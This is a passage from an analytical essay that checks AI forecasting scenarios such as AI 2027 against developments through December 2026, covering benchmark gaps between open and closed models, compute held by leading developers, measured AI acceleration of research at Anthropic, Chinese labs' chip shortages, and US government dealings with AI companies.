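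The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, so the second figure is probably closer to the truth. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 92 percent of the leader's score on the Artificial Analysis index Raschka used, but only 72 percent on another Artificial Analysis index, where it has 47 points and Fable 5.2 has 65.

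The companies' scientists have run into the same difficulty in looking for a measure to base common limits on. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives an example in which ranking by loss would put the wrong model ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while o3 scored 149.

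### Who has the chips

Dean forecast for AI 2027 that two or three American companies would have similar amounts of compute, and so far this looks right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute each of five developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five |
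|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The estimates for Google and Meta have the widest ranges because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips among research, advertising, search and cloud customers. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company discloses the electrical power of its data centers. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, a little faster than the 3.4-fold annual growth Dean expected for a leader.

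Dean's forecast implies a world stock of nearly 19 million H100-equivalents at that date. If that is about right, OpenAI used some 9 percent of the world's AI compute, and all five developers together used about a third. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A government that wanted to pool the country's chips would have to divert most of them from other uses.

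The gap between the companies is also narrowing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. If computing power grows in line with spending, Anthropic will close the gap in the table in about 16 months, around April 2027. Both companies have very large orders outstanding, so a delayed data center or a bad year for fundraising could easily change that date.

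Ownership of AI compute, however, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. The owners benefit from having several customers, and they can help a company that has fallen behind catch up in a year by selling it capacity. Amazon and Google do this for Anthropic, although Google's own models compete with Claude.

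SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the fifth-largest developer is supplying the second- and third-largest. This resembles a route to consolidation that Lifland described, in which a leader buys its rivals' chips because it can do more with them. But nobody had to order these deals, and they strengthen two companies rather than one.

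OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. With around a billion users, the company can't easily devote all its chips to its own research, as a secretive leader might like to. Readers of AI 2027 complained that the scenario left out this commercial pressure.

### Faster research, and rivals who kept up

Anthropic has published the most about AI speeding up AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the percentages are uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

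Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier in the year, breaks the work into parts. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude's least developed skill was judgment. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Its best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 64 percent. Because the human had erred in every case, this doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. But the test is rare evidence about research taste, on which the AI Futures Project's newer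 model largely depends.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's capabilities index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

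These figures allow a rough comparison with AI 2027's progress multiplier, which covers only the algorithmic half of progress. If AI caused the whole acceleration and compute grew as usual, the multiplier m follows from

½ × m + ½ × 1 = 1.9, so m = 2.8.

If AI caused only 60 percent of it, m is about 2.1. In the scenario, m is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic in October was about on schedule. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the company several months ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor.) An index score is a rough proxy for algorithmic progress, and METR warned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks.

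Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the scenario is on schedule. In OpenAI's internal data, he found that the length of real tasks its agents finish with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 projected. Real work is messier than benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because a company can improve its models twice as fast with AIs that still need a person to break up the work for them. What METR heard from employees also supports this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are right, much of that gain does not turn into faster progress for the company, as Bradbury's argument about scarce experiments would predict, but people also overrate their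 own speedups.

So the feedback loop exists, at about the strength AI 2027 gave it for this date, but it has not left any of the American companies behind. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, and a year later OpenAI and Google were still trading first place with it. OpenAI was probably accelerating as well. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI's pretraining, which had barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

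This isn't strong evidence against the scenarios, because a multiplier of 2 or 3 has little effect on a close race. With m at 2.8, a two-month lead amounts to less than six months of extra research at human pace, which a rival can make up with one good idea or a larger cluster. In AI 2027, the same lead amounts to almost three years of such research by August 2027. The loop's effect on the field will remain untested until one company's multiplier rises well above 3 while its competitors' do not. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement.

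### Mythos and the models nobody else has

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, saying that it had made a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's limited release is the nearest real counterpart to OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-2 to itself.

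Part of the resemblance is real. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview before outsiders did. In a poll of 130 staff that March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. So for some months, the company's research benefited from a model that competitors couldn't buy or study.

The differences are larger. On June 9, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, whereas OpenBrain's rivals wait six months for a product. Holding the model back also did not leave other companies helpless. The British government's AI Security Institute reports that two models that April showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, and the second was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If two companies make the same advance in the same month, neither gains much by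 hiding it. Amodei even describes restraint as a commercial sacrifice. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

METR's visit produced better evidence for the scenarios. Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, around the end of August, and around the end of September. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included with the public ones. Outsiders comparing products would have missed it, just as rivals in AI 2027 misjudge how far ahead OpenBrain is.

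Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others a road map for going faster. This is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race, but such secrecy also helps preserve a lead in methods. Kokotajlo's 2025 complaint that secrecy keeps outside scientists from checking what matters applies here too, since METR wrote that the public must now rely on its judgment more than it would like.

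Training methods seem to matter more than most outsiders assumed. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, several with far fewer. The Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario includes a limit at that size, meant to cover powerful open models, but these Claude models would have fallen below it. A rival can buy chips, but it has to discover a better training method, copy it or hire someone who knows it.

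Companies have also disclosed some information. When Pachocki proposed his common limits, he published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, including those of an internal model stronger than any on sale. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. A month later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also suggested that developers wait for a time before using a new model to build its successor, which resembles the nine-month rule Lifland and his colleagues had proposed in August. No leader in AI 2027 does anything like this. Companies do use their best models internally before releasing them and hide how they made them, but these hidden models have not yet let one company pull ahead of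 the rest.

### Many Chinese companies, few chips

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so how far the best open-weight models lag is a fair guide to China's position. Epoch AI has collected its estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models* since 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu published in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* considers how far the gap could widen.

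| Estimate | What it covers | Behind the best closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Possible lag of Chinese models | up to 9 months |

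The lag in general capability has stayed at three or four months for over a year, while the frontier has sped up. If the frontier has moved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as METR found for Anthropic, a 93-day lag now equals about six months of progress at the old pace, twice as much as a three-month lag did before. The capability gap grows even though the lag stays the same, as with the two cars in Kokotajlo's example. The estimates come from different indexes, so the doubling is only approximate. The lag is longer in hacking, which governments watch most closely. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

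A Chinese project is therefore not in second place. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rank between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. In AI 2027, China is in second place because it steals Agent-2 in early 2027, a date that hasn't come yet. By most accounts, distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps Chinese companies keep up. Several of them deny relying on it. Anthropic described new defenses against distillation in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with them.

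Chinese laboratories show no sign of merging or pooling their chips. In AI 2027, Beijing starts both in mid-2026. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture given at Harvard in October, shows the companies still publishing under their own names, Zhipu in February, June and August and Moonshot in July. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after the lecture, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched a competing flagship in mid-November. The companies in AI 2027 begin by quietly sharing ideas, which outsiders would not notice, although they would notice the pooling of chips.

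The chip shortage that was supposed to cause the pooling is worse than the scenario assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. AI 2027 gave China 12 percent for mid-2026, but its figure includes smuggled chips and Epoch AI's does not. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, though the US Commerce Department has recently tightened the rules on that. Using Dean's figure for the world stock, 5 percent is a little under a million H100-equivalents. Beijing would have to give one company every legally bought chip in the country for that company to have about half of OpenAI's compute. In the story, DeepCent reaches the same position with three-quarters of China's chips.

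China also has no site like the one at Tianwan in the scenario. Huawei has built a large AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the center's capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Money is also short, as China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Perhaps the most telling evidence is a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. If China's government were pooling the nation's compute, it would be unlikely to let one of its best laboratories run short while others had chips to spare. On present evidence, the scenarios were wrong about when China would consolidate and may be wrong about whether it will. China's leadership is behaving much as it would if it shared Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the race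 and wanted useful AI more than first place.

### Control without a merger

None of the United States government's many actions toward AI companies since 2025 has reduced their number. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds most like a national project. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for scientific research. A month later the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Like the Commission's 2024 proposal, the mission spreads the work over many firms, but its purpose is to do science with AI, not to reach AGI first.

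The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to the tool used in the scenarios, the Defense Production Act. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Amodei said that officials had threatened both to invoke the Act to force the company to drop its conditions and to declare it a supply-chain risk. He pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

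The government carried out the second threat. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

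So a president's officials sought to use the Defense Production Act more than a year before the president in AI 2027 uses it. They wanted control over how the military may use a product, not over anyone's data centers, and the dispute drove the government away from one of the country's strongest developers. This fits Lifland's worry about official favor better than it fits a merger. If the Pentagon buys only from Anthropic's competitors, it helps them without shutting anyone down, although Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year.

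Washington's arrangement with the industry as a whole is looser. In September Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Trump disagreed. On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Altman has suggested that the companies could use the Accord to discuss the common limits Pachocki proposed. This kind of arrangement gives the government some view into the six companies but no direct control over them, and it is based on the assumption that all six will continue to exist.

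Antitrust law works against consolidation more directly. Days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

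In Veld's scenario, two of the three leading companies merge privately within weeks. If a joint statement about pacing can bring a lawsuit, such a merger looks much harder than he made it. A merger by presidential order would avoid some of these obstacles. But Aschenbrenner expected one in 2027 or 2028, after officials had become frightened, and in AI 2027 the president acts in November 2027, when the American lead is disappearing. Neither condition held in December 2026. Officials were at odds with one leading company but on fair terms with the others, and the best Chinese model was still about three months behind.
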